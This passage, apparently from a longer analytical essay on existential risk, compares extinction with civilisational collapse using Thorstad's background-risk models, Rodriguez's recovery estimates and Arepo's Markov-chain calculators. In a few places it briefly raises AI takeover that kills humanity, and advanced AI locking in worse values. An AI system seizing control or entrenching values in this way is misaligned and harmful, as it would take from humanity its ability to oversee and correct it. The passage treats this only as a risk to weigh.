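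They also point out that this doubt wouldn't support Maxipok. If only the end of civilisation has lasting effects, the aim should be to preserve any civilisation that humans started, including one run by AI systems that had killed every human. Preventing an AI takeover would then no longer be a priority.

### How background risk shrinks the stakes

Parfit's comparison of the two wars relies on a very long future, which humanity may not have. The philosopher David Thorstad examines this problem in *High risk, low reward*, using a simple model that he takes from Ord. Every century has the same value, and in every century humanity faces the same risk of extinction, *r*. The chance of surviving *n* centuries is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, and adding up those chances gives the expected number of further centuries:

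(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + … = (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

Toby Ord puts the total existential risk for roughly the present century at one in six. If that risk continued in every later century, humanity could expect to survive only (5/6) ÷ (1/6) = 5 more centuries. At a risk of 0.1% per century, it could expect 999. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, calculates that even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving the billion years Parfit imagined would require a risk below about two in a million per century.

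The gap between extinction and mass death is much smaller if humanity's future is short. Suppose the survivors of a war that killed 99% of people needed three centuries to rebuild, that those centuries had almost no value, and that the one-in-six risk continued throughout. The war would leave (5/6)³, or 58%, of the expected value, so *L* would be 0.42 and extinction would be 2.4 times as bad as the war. In a safe million-year future, the same three centuries would be 0.03% of the total, and extinction would be over 3,000 times as bad. If rebuilding in the short future took four centuries, *L* would rise to 0.52. The difference between peace and the 99% war would then be larger than the difference between that war and extinction, reversing Parfit's ranking.

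The remaining years of people now alive are a noticeable part of all future years of human life if humanity's future is short. If these people have 40 years left on average and the population stays constant, those years make up 8% of a five-century future, but only 0.004% of a million-year one.

*L* is this high only if the danger continues during the rebuilding. A society of farmers has no missiles or gene laboratories, so its risk of extinction might be close to zero. The five expected centuries would then begin after the recovery, and the calculated loss would be almost zero. Few people would accept that as a full measure of the harm of nearly 8 billion deaths, but it follows from adding up value regardless of when it occurs or whose it is.

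Thorstad himself argues against the belief that a high risk of extinction makes reducing that risk more important. In his model, halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Halving a higher risk is more likely to save humanity, but the future it saves is shorter in expectation, and the two effects cancel out. If the value of each century grows over time, reducing risk is worth more, but only modestly so when risk is high. With a risk of 20% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1 times the value of the present century if value is constant, 0.5 times if it grows linearly, and 4.5 times if it grows with the square of time.

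The same reasoning applies to removing one danger while others remain. Thorstad reworks an estimate by Millett and Snyder-Beattie of the value of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological extinction by a relative 1%. They assumed that 10 billion people would otherwise live on for a million years, and in their most favourable case, saving a year of life cost about 13 cents. With a total risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to $50, because another catastrophe would probably cut short most of the future saved from the pandemic. Similarly, an AI system that prevented wars would bring less benefit if other large risks remained.

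The main reply to Thorstad is that risk may fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a "time of perils" between gaining the power to destroy themselves and learning to control it. The table uses Thorstad's formula for this case and assumes a risk of one in six per century during that period.

| Length of dangerous period | Expected centuries if later risk is 1% | If later risk is 0.1% | If later risk is 0.01% |
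|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 70 | 695 | 6,945 |
| 10 centuries | 20 | 166 | 1,619 |
| 50 centuries | 5 | 5 | 6 |

A long future therefore needs both a short dangerous period and a very low risk afterwards. Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting these. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates all natural risks combined at only one in 10,000 per century, and engineered diseases could travel to Mars with the colonists. Greater political unity would help, since countries now neglect harm to foreigners, but Thorstad argues that it would lead large countries to give the problem at most 20 times as much weight.

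Even so, a modest chance of reaching safety restores much of the value. Someone who gives a 10% probability to two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.1% per century, and 90% to a permanent risk of one in six per century, should expect humanity to survive for about 74 centuries. Almost all of that expected time comes from the case in which the danger passes, where Parfit's gap remains large.

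We can learn little about takeovers from these models because they treat every existential catastrophe as extinction. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model to risks that change over time but keeps the assumption that nothing of value follows extinction. Without that assumption, *m* could be surprisingly high if humanity's own future would be short. If AI systems lasted 1,000 centuries and produced 1% as much value per century as humans, their future would be worth ten human centuries. If humanity would otherwise have had five centuries left, *m* would be 10/5 = 2.

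Thorstad also sets aside the possibility that AI ends the dangerous period. That possibility matters more to a decision about AI than space travel or wisdom does. Suppose that without AI the risk would stay at one in six per century forever, and that building AI now would bring a 50% chance of a takeover that left the future worthless and otherwise a risk of 0.1% per century. Building it now would give about 500 expected centuries, compared with only five if it were never built. But if a century of preparation would cut the chance of takeover to 10%, waiting would give about 750, even with the one-in-six chance that humanity destroyed itself in the meantime.

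## Whether survivors of a collapse would live on and rebuild

The collapse loss, *L*, depends heavily on whether the survivors of a disaster would eventually regain an industrial civilisation. Enough of them would have to stay alive and have children, and their descendants would then have to rebuild industry. The chance of recovery is the product of the two:

chance of recovery = chance that the survivors don't die out × chance that their descendants regain industry if they don't

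If both chances were 95%, recovery would be about 90% likely.

Luisa Rodriguez has done the most detailed work on both steps. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* (2020), she imagines three catastrophes and asks whether the survivors would die out within about a generation. She defines collapse as nearly all the world's industrial farming, water, power, transport, communications and government failing together for more than six months.

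| Deaths | Survivors | Example | Other damage | Her verdict on extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | Pandemic | None | "Exceedingly unlikely" |
| 90% | 800 million | Nuclear war with nuclear winter | Wrecked infrastructure, severe cooling | "Very unlikely" |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | War with nuclear and biological weapons | Wrecked infrastructure, temporary cooling | "Fairly unlikely" |

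### Food, fallout and fighting

Rodriguez doubts that the pandemic would cause a worldwide collapse. One commenter on her study was even more confident that it wouldn't, arguing that halving the population would double the farmland and stored food per survivor. Another replied that workers afraid of infection might abandon power stations and food plants while the disease was still spreading.

If everything did fail, people would at first live on what was left in shops, warehouses and grain stores. Rodriguez calls this time the grace period, a term from Lewis Dartnell's book *The Knowledge*, and survivors could use it to learn to farm and fish. Her study estimates that the supplies would keep billions of people alive for several months to a year. In a later interview, Wiblin and Harris (2021), *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, she said that grain shared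 among 4 billion people would last only a week or two.

The discrepancy matters much more for how many people would starve than for whether humanity would go extinct, because smaller populations use up stocks more slowly. Food that would last 4 billion people a week would last 800,000 people 96 years. Most of it would rot first, so Rodriguez assumes a grace period of between several years and a few decades in her worst case. Many people would also already know how to farm. Between 1 and 2 billion people live by subsistence farming. If only a tenth of the lower number survived the pandemic's first effects with their land and tools, and half of those then died, 50 million would remain.

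Nuclear winter would make farming much harder. Rodriguez's 90% death toll is somewhat worse than the 80% that Xia and colleagues found for their largest war. She cites models in which temperatures fall by 10–30°C in the Northern Hemisphere but by only 5–10°C in the Southern. Crops might therefore still grow in Australia, New Zealand and perhaps parts of South America and central Africa. Fishing would also continue. The cold would last ten years at most, and she expects between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions of people to survive.

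She thinks radiation would kill many people without threatening the species. An older study found that a 10,000-megaton war would make 30% of the Northern Hemisphere's land lethally radioactive. Today's American and Russian arsenals hold about 2,500 megatons, so she scales the figure down to 7.5%. The world's roughly 440 civilian reactors would add to the danger if their safety systems failed, but Australia has only one.

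Violence is harder to estimate. Rodriguez expects armed groups to seize food and kill their rivals or let them starve, until the supplies can feed everyone who is left. After that, fighting would be more dangerous than sharing. Sociologists have mostly seen people cooperate after disasters, but Rodriguez points out that those people expected help to arrive. A commenter objected that leaders also fight for power and revenge, and that some groups might regain access to nuclear weapons before anyone had restored laws or treaties. Even so, it would be difficult to kill scattered bands on several continents. Rodriguez worries more about a case where only one region stays habitable and everyone crowds into it.

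### How few people would be enough

A **minimum viable population** is the smallest group with enough genetic diversity to keep reproducing over many generations. Rodriguez estimates it at 100 to 1,000 people with a reasonable balance of the sexes. Her main example is the world's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews, who descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but their numbers have grown rapidly. This shows that a small gene pool need not be fatal, but those ancestors lived among much larger societies, so it doesn't show that 350 people could survive on their own.

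With 800,000 survivors, there would be enough people in total, but individual groups might be too small. If they lived in groups of ten spread evenly over the world's land, each group would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. Groups of a hundred would have to search an area the size of the San Francisco Bay Area. Rodriguez thinks rivers, roads and abandoned cities would bring people together within a generation, unless fear of infection kept them apart for that long.

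Her strongest argument is that every group would have to fail. If there are *n* groups, and each independently has a probability *p* of dying out, the chance that all of them die out is *p*ⁿ. For 800,000 survivors, this gives:

| Size of each group | Number of groups | Chance of extinction if *p* = 99% | If *p* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800 | 1 in 3,000 | Almost zero |
| 10,000 | 80 | 45% | 1 in 5,000 |
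| 100,000 | 8 | 92% | 43% |

Rodriguez considers 99% far too pessimistic for the larger groups. She would say no more than 90% for a group of 10,000 and 80% for a group of 100,000. At 80%, the chance of extinction is 17% (0.8⁸).

The calculation assumes that the groups survive or die out independently, and she acknowledges that shared dangers would raise the risk. They could raise it enormously. Suppose there are 80 groups, each with a 90% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance of extinction is about 1 in 5,000. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the cold or a persistent disease is so bad everywhere that each group has a 99.9% chance of dying out, and that otherwise each has a chance of about 89%. Each group's average chance of dying out is still about 90%, but the chance of extinction rises to 9%.

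Rodriguez guesses that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000, even without cold or wrecked infrastructure. Like her three verdicts, this is a judgement informed by rough calculations. The hours she reports spending on each topic total 13 to 23, and her sources range from academic papers and expert interviews to what she calls "random unvetted websites". The broad conclusion is still fairly well supported, because a disaster that kills 90% of people leaves nearly a million times as many survivors as a minimum viable population of 1,000.

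### Farming and industry a second time

Survivors who kept their farms and tools might not regress very far. In a second study, Rodriguez considers a worse case, in which survivors' descendants have lost farming and industry and live as hunter-gatherers. She drafted it in 2019 and 2020. When she posted it in 2022, she labelled it outdated and warned that parts were probably badly wrong.

Farming seems the easier of the two to regain. After the last ice age ended some 11,700 years ago and the climate became more stable, people in several separate regions began farming within about 5,000 years of one another. Rodriguez infers that people would quickly start farming again wherever the climate allowed it.

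Industrialisation began independently only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. Some historians think Rome or Song-dynasty China came close, which would suggest that it was bound to happen eventually. Others think it required a rare combination of cheap coal, colonies, high wages and a culture of invention. We can't tell which view is right from a single case, and industry spread from Britain too quickly for anyone else to invent it on their own.

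Rodriguez therefore makes two guesses about how long industry would take to appear after farming if history ran again. Her central guess is 10,000 years on average, roughly how long it took the first time. Her pessimistic guess is 90,000 years, which assumes that humanity was lucky and would industrialise as quickly as it did in only one of ten reruns.

She then adjusts these times for what the survivors would inherit, using a separate multiplier for each factor. A multiplier of 2 means recovery goes twice as fast.

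| Factor | Effect on speed of recovery |
|---|---|
| Depleted resources, offset by leftover materials | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Books and other surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 |
| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 |

Multiplied together, these factors make recovery about 3 to 90 times faster. That shortens the central guess to 100 to 3,700 years and the pessimistic one to 1,000 to 33,000 years.

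The largest multiplier has the least evidence. Rodriguez argues that religions and political ideas often outlast buildings and tools, and that medieval people would have progressed much faster if they had understood the scientific method. She calls this view "very speculative". Without this multiplier, the product of the others is between 0.5 and 9, so recovery could take longer than the original industrialisation did.

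### From recovery times to a probability

Rodriguez turns these times into probabilities by asking whether a natural disaster, such as an asteroid impact or a supervolcano, would wipe people out first. Her results match a simple formula for a race between two random events. If recovery takes *M* years on average and natural extinction takes *E* years on average, then:

chance of recovering first = *E* ÷ (*E* + *M*)

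The genus *Homo* has survived for so long that its natural risk of extinction is probably below 1 in 870,000 a year, so she sets *E* at 870,000. If *M* is 30,000, the chance of recovery is 870,000 ÷ 900,000, or 97%. She also tries a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, the highest rate plausibly consistent with the shorter history of *Homo sapiens* alone.

| Average time to recover industry | Chance of recovery at 1 in 870,000 a year | At 1 in 14,000 a year |
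|---|---|---|
| 100–3,700 years | 99.6–99.99% | 81–99% |
| 1,000–33,000 years | 97–99.9% | 32–93% |
| 300,000 years, as long as the first time | 74% | 4.5% |

Her main estimate of 97% to 99.99% uses only the lower rate of natural extinction and the faster recovery times. Without the multiplier for institutions, the bottom of that range would fall to about 84%.

A lower figure is quoted more widely. *Civilisation resilience*, a page from 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation where Rodriguez later worked, credits her with an estimate of roughly 90% to 97% for eventual recovery after a nuclear disaster that killed between 90% and 99.99% of people. The page lists reasons for optimism but doesn't show how the chance of avoiding extinction was combined with the chance of regaining industry. Multiplying 93% for the first by 97% for the second would give about 90%, the bottom of the range. The page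 also says that very little research exists and that the estimate could be mistaken.

### Depleted coal, oil and minerals

A second industrial revolution would begin with fewer easily available resources than the first. People have already extracted much of the most accessible coal and oil, and extracting what remains often requires machinery that survivors wouldn't have. A commenter on Rodriguez's second study argued that expensive energy and minerals could prevent recovery rather than just delay it. If output grew more slowly than the population, each improvement would feed more people without making anyone richer, leaving no surplus to invest in industry. Economists call this a Malthusian trap.

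Rodriguez replies that large amounts of shallow coal remain. In 2018, the North Antelope Rochelle surface mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons, twice the output of all of Britain in 1850. This is good evidence that the coal exists, but the mine's workers use huge modern machines. Survivors with picks and carts would dig far less, and they might live on another continent.

Charcoal burns hotter than coal, and people can keep making it as long as they replant the trees, but it needs a lot of land. If a hectare of managed woodland supplied as much heat each year as 2.5 tons of coal, replacing Britain's 1850 coal output would take 20 million hectares, almost the area of Great Britain. After a disaster that killed most people, much more land per person would be available for woodland, but land would become scarce again as the population grew.

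Wind and water could supply some of the electricity. Researchers who fitted a generator to a traditional windmill produced more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours in a year, while the average European uses about 40,000 across all forms of energy. During the war in Bosnia, people built floating river generators from car alternators. Such generators would power workshops and radios, but making steel, brick and cement takes intense heat, which industry now gets mostly from fossil fuels.

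Survivors would have plenty of metal. Iron and steel objects can last for centuries, so survivors could melt down scrap from abandoned cities instead of mining ore. In the 1980s, a machinist built an entire metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap. Survivors could also save time by copying finished parts they found, such as precise metal screws, the first of which took two or three hundred years of gradual improvement to make.

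Phosphorus, an essential fertiliser, would be harder to supply, because much of what farmers use washes away into rivers and seas. Crushed bones would supply small farms. Rodriguez believes the remaining mineral deposits could last for centuries, but people would need to relearn enough geology and chemistry to use them.

Together, these replies make it likely that industry would be physically possible, but they leave open whether it would be economically viable. Rodriguez's formula can't represent a permanent failure to recover, because it assumes that people always recover if they survive long enough. If there is a 10% chance that industry couldn't restart without cheap fossil fuels, the chance of recovery is at most 90%, however low the rate of natural extinction is.

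### Climate, lost skills and combined disasters

Climate was the main reason Rodriguez became more pessimistic. By 2022, she thought global warming might make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers and keep temperatures high for hundreds of thousands of years. If recovery took 300,000 years because of this, her formula would give 74% even at the lower rate of natural extinction. A return to ice-age conditions could also prevent farming, as could a disease that destroyed the grass family, which includes wheat, rice and maize.

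Survivors might also lose skills. In small populations, most pupils are worse than their teacher, and too few people are learning for anyone to surpass the teacher and make up the loss. The people of the Torres Islands in the Pacific lost the ability to build seagoing canoes. Europeans stopped making concrete for well over a thousand years, despite having Roman buildings to study. Well-equipped explorers have starved where local people lived comfortably, including more than a hundred members of the Franklin expedition in the Arctic.

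Modern survivors could learn from libraries, which the islanders and explorers lacked. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, and roughly 80,000 of them are in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Books and microfilm there could last for centuries and teach people about germs, crop rotation and basic chemistry, although practical skills such as surgery are much harder to learn by reading.

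Some readers think Rodriguez is too cautious about recovery. One argued that people who knew aircraft and cannon were possible could get from foraging to something like ancient Athens in a century, and industrialize in one more. Another suggested that poor countries that recently caught up with rich ones are a better guide than the whole of human history. But those countries could buy machines and hire engineers from abroad, which nobody could do after a global collapse.

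Several disasters at once would be worse than the sum of their separate effects. Working ports would make a cold decade easier to survive, and stored food would help people survive a plague, but a war could destroy both. One commenter on Rodriguez's first study thought she overstated the danger from present weapons. He or she expected most of the risk of extinction to come from future wars with millions of nuclear warheads, many kinds of engineered disease and billions of drones that hunted down survivors. Rodriguez's three cases are little help in judging the effects of such a war, because its weapons would keep killing people after the initial catastrophe.

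Preparation could improve survivors' chances. 80,000 Hours recommends work on refuges and on foods that need little sunlight. These measures would help people survive more than they would help them rebuild, since they don't replace cheap coal.

Few people study these questions, and their work is not independent. Dartnell, whose book supplies much of the evidence on rebuilding, also supervised both of Rodriguez's studies. David Denkenberger, who directs a group that researches emergency food, was one of the experts she consulted about nuclear winter. All three appear in 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), a collection of interviews with 13 experts. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among separate teams would be.

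### Evidence from past collapses

People have recovered from many large disasters. The Black Death killed about half of Europe's population, but the survivors had more land each and could demand higher wages. Some historians see it as a cause of the Industrial Revolution, though others find that the gains faded within a century. European diseases killed up to 90% of the people in some parts of the Americas. The western Roman Empire broke up gradually, while the eastern empire and other civilisations carried on.

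Hiroshima recovered surprisingly fast. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Rodriguez recalls that about 90% of the city's buildings were burned or reduced to rubble. Trains were running again by about the second day, and most of the remaining homes had electricity within about a month. But the rest of Japan could send workers, food and equipment.

All these recoveries had outside help or undamaged neighbours, so none shows what would happen if every region failed together. No industrial society has fallen back to farming by hand and then rebuilt. Losing global supply chains would make recovery harder for modern survivors than it was for medieval Europeans, but printed manuals and scrapyards full of steel would make it easier.

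Humanity's long record of survival is also limited as evidence because nobody would be here to study it if a past disaster had killed everyone. *Extinction of the human species* notes that extinction would require events that have been very improbable in the past or have never happened, which leaves its likelihood deeply uncertain. The natural risk that Rodriguez uses for *E* comes from the same survival record, which also provides no evidence about dangers that people might create while rebuilding.

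### What the recovery odds imply for *L*

Permanent stagnation would destroy nearly all of humanity's long-term potential, so the chance of failing to recover can be added directly to *L*. With the range from 80,000 Hours, that chance contributes 0.03 to 0.10.

The delay also adds to *L*. In a million-year future that ends at a fixed date, losing 3,700 years would add less than 0.004, but losing 33,000 would add 0.033, as much as a 3% chance of never recovering.

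If failure to recover were the only loss, extinction would be between 10 and 33 times as bad as the collapse. Any chance that the rebuilt civilisation would be worse or less safe would narrow that gap. One commenter on Rodriguez's second study, who also worried that worse values might become permanent, put the total loss of long-term potential at very roughly 10%. With the slowest recovery in Rodriguez's pessimistic range and the highest rate of natural extinction, recovery would be only 32% likely, so the loss *L* would be at least 0.68 and extinction would be less than 1.5 times as bad as the collapse.

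## Repeated collapses and changed values after recovery

If survivors have a 90% chance of rebuilding industry, *L* is 0.10 only if the rebuilt civilisation would have prospects as good as ours. Its people would have to get through the age of nuclear weapons and engineered diseases again, probably with less coal and oil, and perhaps under worse governments. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill puts the chance of recovery at 95% or more with today's natural resources, but below 90% if people have already used up the easily accessible fossil fuels. Both estimates are for a single recovery and don't cover what happens after it.

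### Civilisation as a series of states

In *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe*, the EA Forum writer Arepo argues that what matters for the long term is whether humanity ever reaches lasting safety, so recovery is the wrong thing to measure. Humanity might collapse and rebuild several times on the way. Arepo therefore models the future as a **Markov chain**, a set of states with a probability for each move between them. Each probability depends only on the present state, not on how civilisation reached it.

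Arepo (2023), in *an improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes*, uses seven states:

- **Preindustrial:** technology from before the Industrial Revolution.
- **Industrial:** factories and engines, but no weapons that could wreck civilisation.
- **Current perils:** the world since 1945, which has such weapons and lives on one planet.
- **Future perils:** the same stage, reached again after a serious setback.
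- **Multiplanetary:** at least two self-sustaining settlements, isolated enough that some disasters would spare one of them.
- **Interstellar:** colonies around at least two stars, or lasting safety gained in some other way.
- **Extinct.**

Only the interstellar and extinct states are permanent. There is no separate state for a civilisation that stagnates forever, because a natural event will eventually destroy it. Given the probability of each move between states, one can calculate the chance of ending in safety from any starting point, and how much a collapse lowers that chance.

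### A worked example

A smaller version with invented numbers shows how the calculation works. Suppose the present civilisation has an 80% chance of reaching safety, a 15% chance of collapsing and a 5% chance of going extinct. Those chances are 50%, 40% and 10% for any later civilisation that gets back to our level. After each collapse, survivors rebuild 90% of the time and otherwise die out.

Let *s* be the chance that a later attempt ends in safety. It can succeed directly, or it can collapse, rebuild and face the same odds again:

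*s* = 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 × *s*

*s* = 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.781

If safety is worth 1 and extinction 0, the value of the future is:

- Today: 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.9 × 0.781 = 0.905
- Just after a collapse: 0.9 × 0.781 = 0.703

So *L* is (0.905 − 0.703) ÷ 0.905, or 0.22, and extinction is about 4.5 times as bad as a collapse. Today's value still includes a 15% risk of collapse because preventing one war wouldn't prevent all the others.

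| Change to the assumptions | Value today | Value after a collapse | *L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.905 | 0.703 | 0.22 |
| Later attempts have today's odds | 0.925 | 0.832 | 0.10 |
| Rebuilding always succeeds | 0.925 | 0.833 | 0.10 |
| Any future that passed through a collapse is worth a fifth less | 0.884 | 0.563 | 0.36 |
| A second collapse is always final | 0.868 | 0.450 | 0.48 |

If later attempts have today's odds, *s* is 0.8 ÷ (1 − 0.15 × 0.9) = 0.925, the same as the present civilisation's chance. The only loss is then the 10% risk of failing to rebuild, so in this case "90% recover" does mean *L* = 0.10. But *L* is also about 0.10 if rebuilding is certain and later attempts keep their worse odds. Rodriguez's optimistic estimates of recovery therefore aren't enough to bring *L* close to zero.

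The 0.36 figure results when the value after a collapse falls by a fifth, from 0.703 to 0.563. Today's value falls only slightly, because little of it comes from futures that include a collapse. Extinction is then only 2.7 times as bad as the collapse.

### Why a later attempt might have different odds

Arepo gives two reasons for expecting a rebuilt civilisation to do worse than ours. Its people would have to start the nuclear age again and survive their own versions of the Cuban missile crisis, while we have already survived ours. They would also have almost none of the fossil fuels that powered our industrialisation. However, they would have at least one catastrophe to learn from and the remains of an advanced society to study.

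If each civilisation uses up the resources that are easiest to reach, the odds of recovery could worsen with every collapse. Arepo very roughly estimates that phosphorus reserves would last 260 to 1,390 years at current rates of use. That might supply 2 to 14 civilisations if each spent a century or two at our level of technology. Humanity would then have a limited number of attempts, and saving resources for later ones could matter more than helping survivors rebuild quickly. A war that destroyed metals and machinery would also be worse than a pandemic that killed as many people but left the metals and machinery intact.

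If resources hardly ran down, humanity might have hundreds of attempts, so Arepo turns to permanent damage. Toxic metals that lowered each attempt's chance of success by a few tenths of a percentage point could cause a large loss overall. Time can also help. The forests would have regrown and the excess carbon dioxide would have left the air after 10,000 years, but not after 500. The models can't represent this difference because they don't record how long each stage lasts.

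Civilisation could suffer a major setback without returning to farming by hand. In GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015), Nick Beckstead imagines a disaster that strikes the few regions where science is strongest. Research might stall for decades, while people could still use and spread existing weapons. During the stall, another catastrophe could cause human extinction, or an authoritarian regime could take over and use existing technology to make its power permanent. *population after a catastrophe* similarly warns that slow population growth would mean a long and risky recovery. A commenter there doubted that even the death of 90% of people would return every region to preindustrial life.

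The same reasoning applies to smaller setbacks. Arepo supposes that the chance of a collapse is 0.2% a year until humanity settles other planets. An economic depression that delayed those settlements by ten years would add about 2 percentage points to the risk of collapse. If a collapse lowered the chance of eventual success by 20%, the depression would reduce the future's expected value by 0.4%. That loss is tiny compared with the loss from extinction, but depressions are far more common. The numbers are Arepo's illustration, and the estimate depends on a depression delaying protective technology but not dangerous technology.

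### What the calculators give

Arepo built two calculators that let people enter their own probabilities, and describes them in *two tools for rethinking existential risk*. The simple one uses a fixed probability for each move. The full one needs about 65 inputs and lets the risks change with technological progress and the number of past collapses. Both assume that an interstellar civilisation would have some enormous fixed value and that everything else would have almost none by comparison. The value lost in a collapse, as a share of the value lost in extinction, is therefore *L*.

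| Inputs | Chance of safety today | Chance after a fall to preindustrial technology | *L* for that fall | *L* for a fall to industrial technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple calculator, Arepo's early estimate | 52% | 23% | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Full calculator, Arepo's pessimistic case | 38% | 22% | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Full calculator, Arepo's optimistic case | 70% | 59% | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Full calculator, Denkenberger's inputs | 62% | 45% | 0.27 | 0.09 |

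Arepo, who claims no special expertise, thinks the pessimistic case is closer to the truth than the optimistic one. In the pessimistic case, extinction would be only a little over twice as bad as a fall to preindustrial technology. The view of Denkenberger, the emergency food researcher whom Rodriguez consulted, falls between the two cases.

Five other people supplied inputs for the simple calculator, and their guesses give an *L* of 0.02, 0.16, 0.19, 0.59 and 0.96 for a fall to preindustrial technology. The lowest value comes from someone who put the risk of extinction at 1% at every stage and expected later civilisations to do nearly as well as ours. The highest, which makes a collapse almost as bad as extinction, comes from a quick estimate by a researcher at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. The researcher gave the present civilisation a 39% chance of going straight to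 lasting safety and later ones no chance of doing so, and thought an industrial society was as likely to die out as to regain modern technology.

Nobody has data that would rule out either end of that range, and Arepo admits that the inputs are guesses. The models are more useful for showing where people disagree. *L* is larger the more someone thinks the present civilisation's chances exceed those of its successors. Someone who is pessimistic about humanity in general could still put *L* near 0.10 if they think those chances are about the same.

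The calculators' largest gap is that neither treats AI separately. Arepo expects artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) to lead quickly to extinction, to lasting safety, or to a world much like the present one with a powerful new tool. That makes AI a transition risk, while nuclear weapons are a background risk. A civilisation that collapsed before building such AI would still face that transition after recovering. In the worked example, the 5% and 10% chances of extinction would have to include any AI takeover that left nothing of value.

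Even a modest *L* can make collapses a large part of the total danger, because they may be much more likely than extinction. Beckstead compares events that kill hundreds of millions of people with events that kill everyone. He thinks humanity would probably recover from the first kind, but that they are far more likely to happen, so he guesses that they threaten the long-term future about as much as direct extinction does. With an *L* of 0.22, a collapse would have to be about 4.5 times as likely as extinction for the two threats to be equal. Beckstead is less sure that milder disasters are more likely than extinction when the cause is AI.

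### Whether good values would return

The worked example cuts the value of a rebuilt future by a fifth to account for worse values and institutions. *Odds of recovering values after collapse?* separates the chance of regaining technology from the chance of regaining political systems and values once the technology is back. It asks readers to imagine 100 rebuilt worlds and estimate how many would have better, similar or worse values than before. A loss of a fifth could mean that all 100 worlds were somewhat worse, or that 20 were worthless and 80 were as good as ours would have been without the collapse.

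Beckstead expects a loss because recent progress has no precedent and nobody fully understands its causes. Over the last few centuries, many countries abolished slavery, became democracies and extended rights to women. He compares humanity to a sapling in the care of someone who knows little about trees. If a storm tore off 40% of its branches, the sapling might live, but the owner couldn't be confident it would still become a great redwood. Past disasters are little reassurance because, apart from the Black Death, which came before this progress began, the worst he lists killed about 5% of the world's population or less. He adds that the Second World War could easily have ended with a worse side in charge.

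In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) says that a catastrophe that killed billions might destroy existing democracies, and he thinks the world is now more democratic than it would be in most reruns of history. He also expects the survivors' culture to be less cooperative, trusting, impartial and open to new moral ideas. He thinks a disaster would have some value as a warning, but not much, and points out that the world is not much better prepared for a pandemic after Covid-19 than it was before.

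These arguments sound plausible, but neither writer tests them in much detail. *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?* (OscarD, 2026) examines them one at a time. It considers a scenario in which a country that is losing the race to superintelligence starts a nuclear war, and a severe nuclear winter then leaves fewer than a billion people alive.

OscarD reaches the opposite conclusion about the destruction of democracies. The war would devastate the United States and Europe, but also Russia, China and much of the Middle East and Africa. The places most likely to fare well are Australia, New Zealand, southern South America and possibly South Africa, which as a group are unusually democratic.

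OscarD partly accepts that today's level of democracy is due to luck. But if many isolated communities survived, the first to industrialise might spread its institutions to the rest, and there is some evidence that democratic institutions help economies grow. People in Australia or New Zealand would also remember democracy for decades or centuries. As further, weak evidence, OscarD had an AI model compile a list of 74 major civilisations and found about four independent origins of democracy: ancient Greece, ancient India, the Iroquois and Tlaxcala in Mexico. Although that is a small number, a few dozen separate societies might be enough for democracy to arise again.

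A collapse could change values for better or worse. Ruthless people might do best in the first months by looting, while cooperative communities might do better over the following years. OscarD expects values after a recovery to be about as good as today's, but is very uncertain and mainly objects to how confident earlier writers were.

OscarD's strongest point, about geography, depends on how much the war cools the climate. A severe nuclear winter would favour the southern democracies because the north would freeze. If the war caused little cooling, large countries that had stayed out of it could keep their industry and dominate the world, whether or not they were democracies.

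In replying to OscarD, Denkenberger raises a harder problem, which is that humanity might not get the centuries it needs to recover morally. A world weakened by disaster might fall under a permanent global totalitarian regime. Or people might build advanced AI while their values were temporarily worse, and the AI could lock those values in.

### Indirect harm from nuclear war

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the cost-benefit case for preventing catastrophes, takes a similar view of nuclear war. In a forum discussion, he agreed that it is unlikely to kill everyone directly and called Ord's estimate of that risk too high. But he argued that most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons is indirect, because a war could make later extinction more likely or lead to a terrible regime that never ends.

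He described two ways this might happen. First, a war could destroy the economies and semiconductor supply chains of the NATO countries and Russia. China might then dominate the world just as powerful AI arrived, which he thinks would make permanent totalitarianism considerably more likely. Second, an all-out war could lead a state to release a hidden arsenal of biological weapons while other countries' defences against disease were in ruins. Neither requires a nuclear winter, or even a worldwide collapse.

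His critic in the discussion asked for evidence about the bioweapons and suspected that the chance of nuclear war leading to AI lock-in this century was below 1 in 100 million. That figure is hard to defend. If the chance of full-scale nuclear war this century is 5%, as Ord estimates, the critic's figure implies that fewer than one such war in five million would lead to lock-in. The critic also said, more plausibly, that researchers have barely studied how likely lock-in is, or how much it matters which country develops advanced AI first.

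In a net-risk calculation, these indirect effects belong in *L*. If a war raised the chance of a worthless permanent regime from 5% to 15%, that alone would reduce the future's expected value by about a tenth (0.10 ÷ 0.95). Including the same regimes as a separate risk would count that loss twice.

### Emergency food and AI safety in one unit

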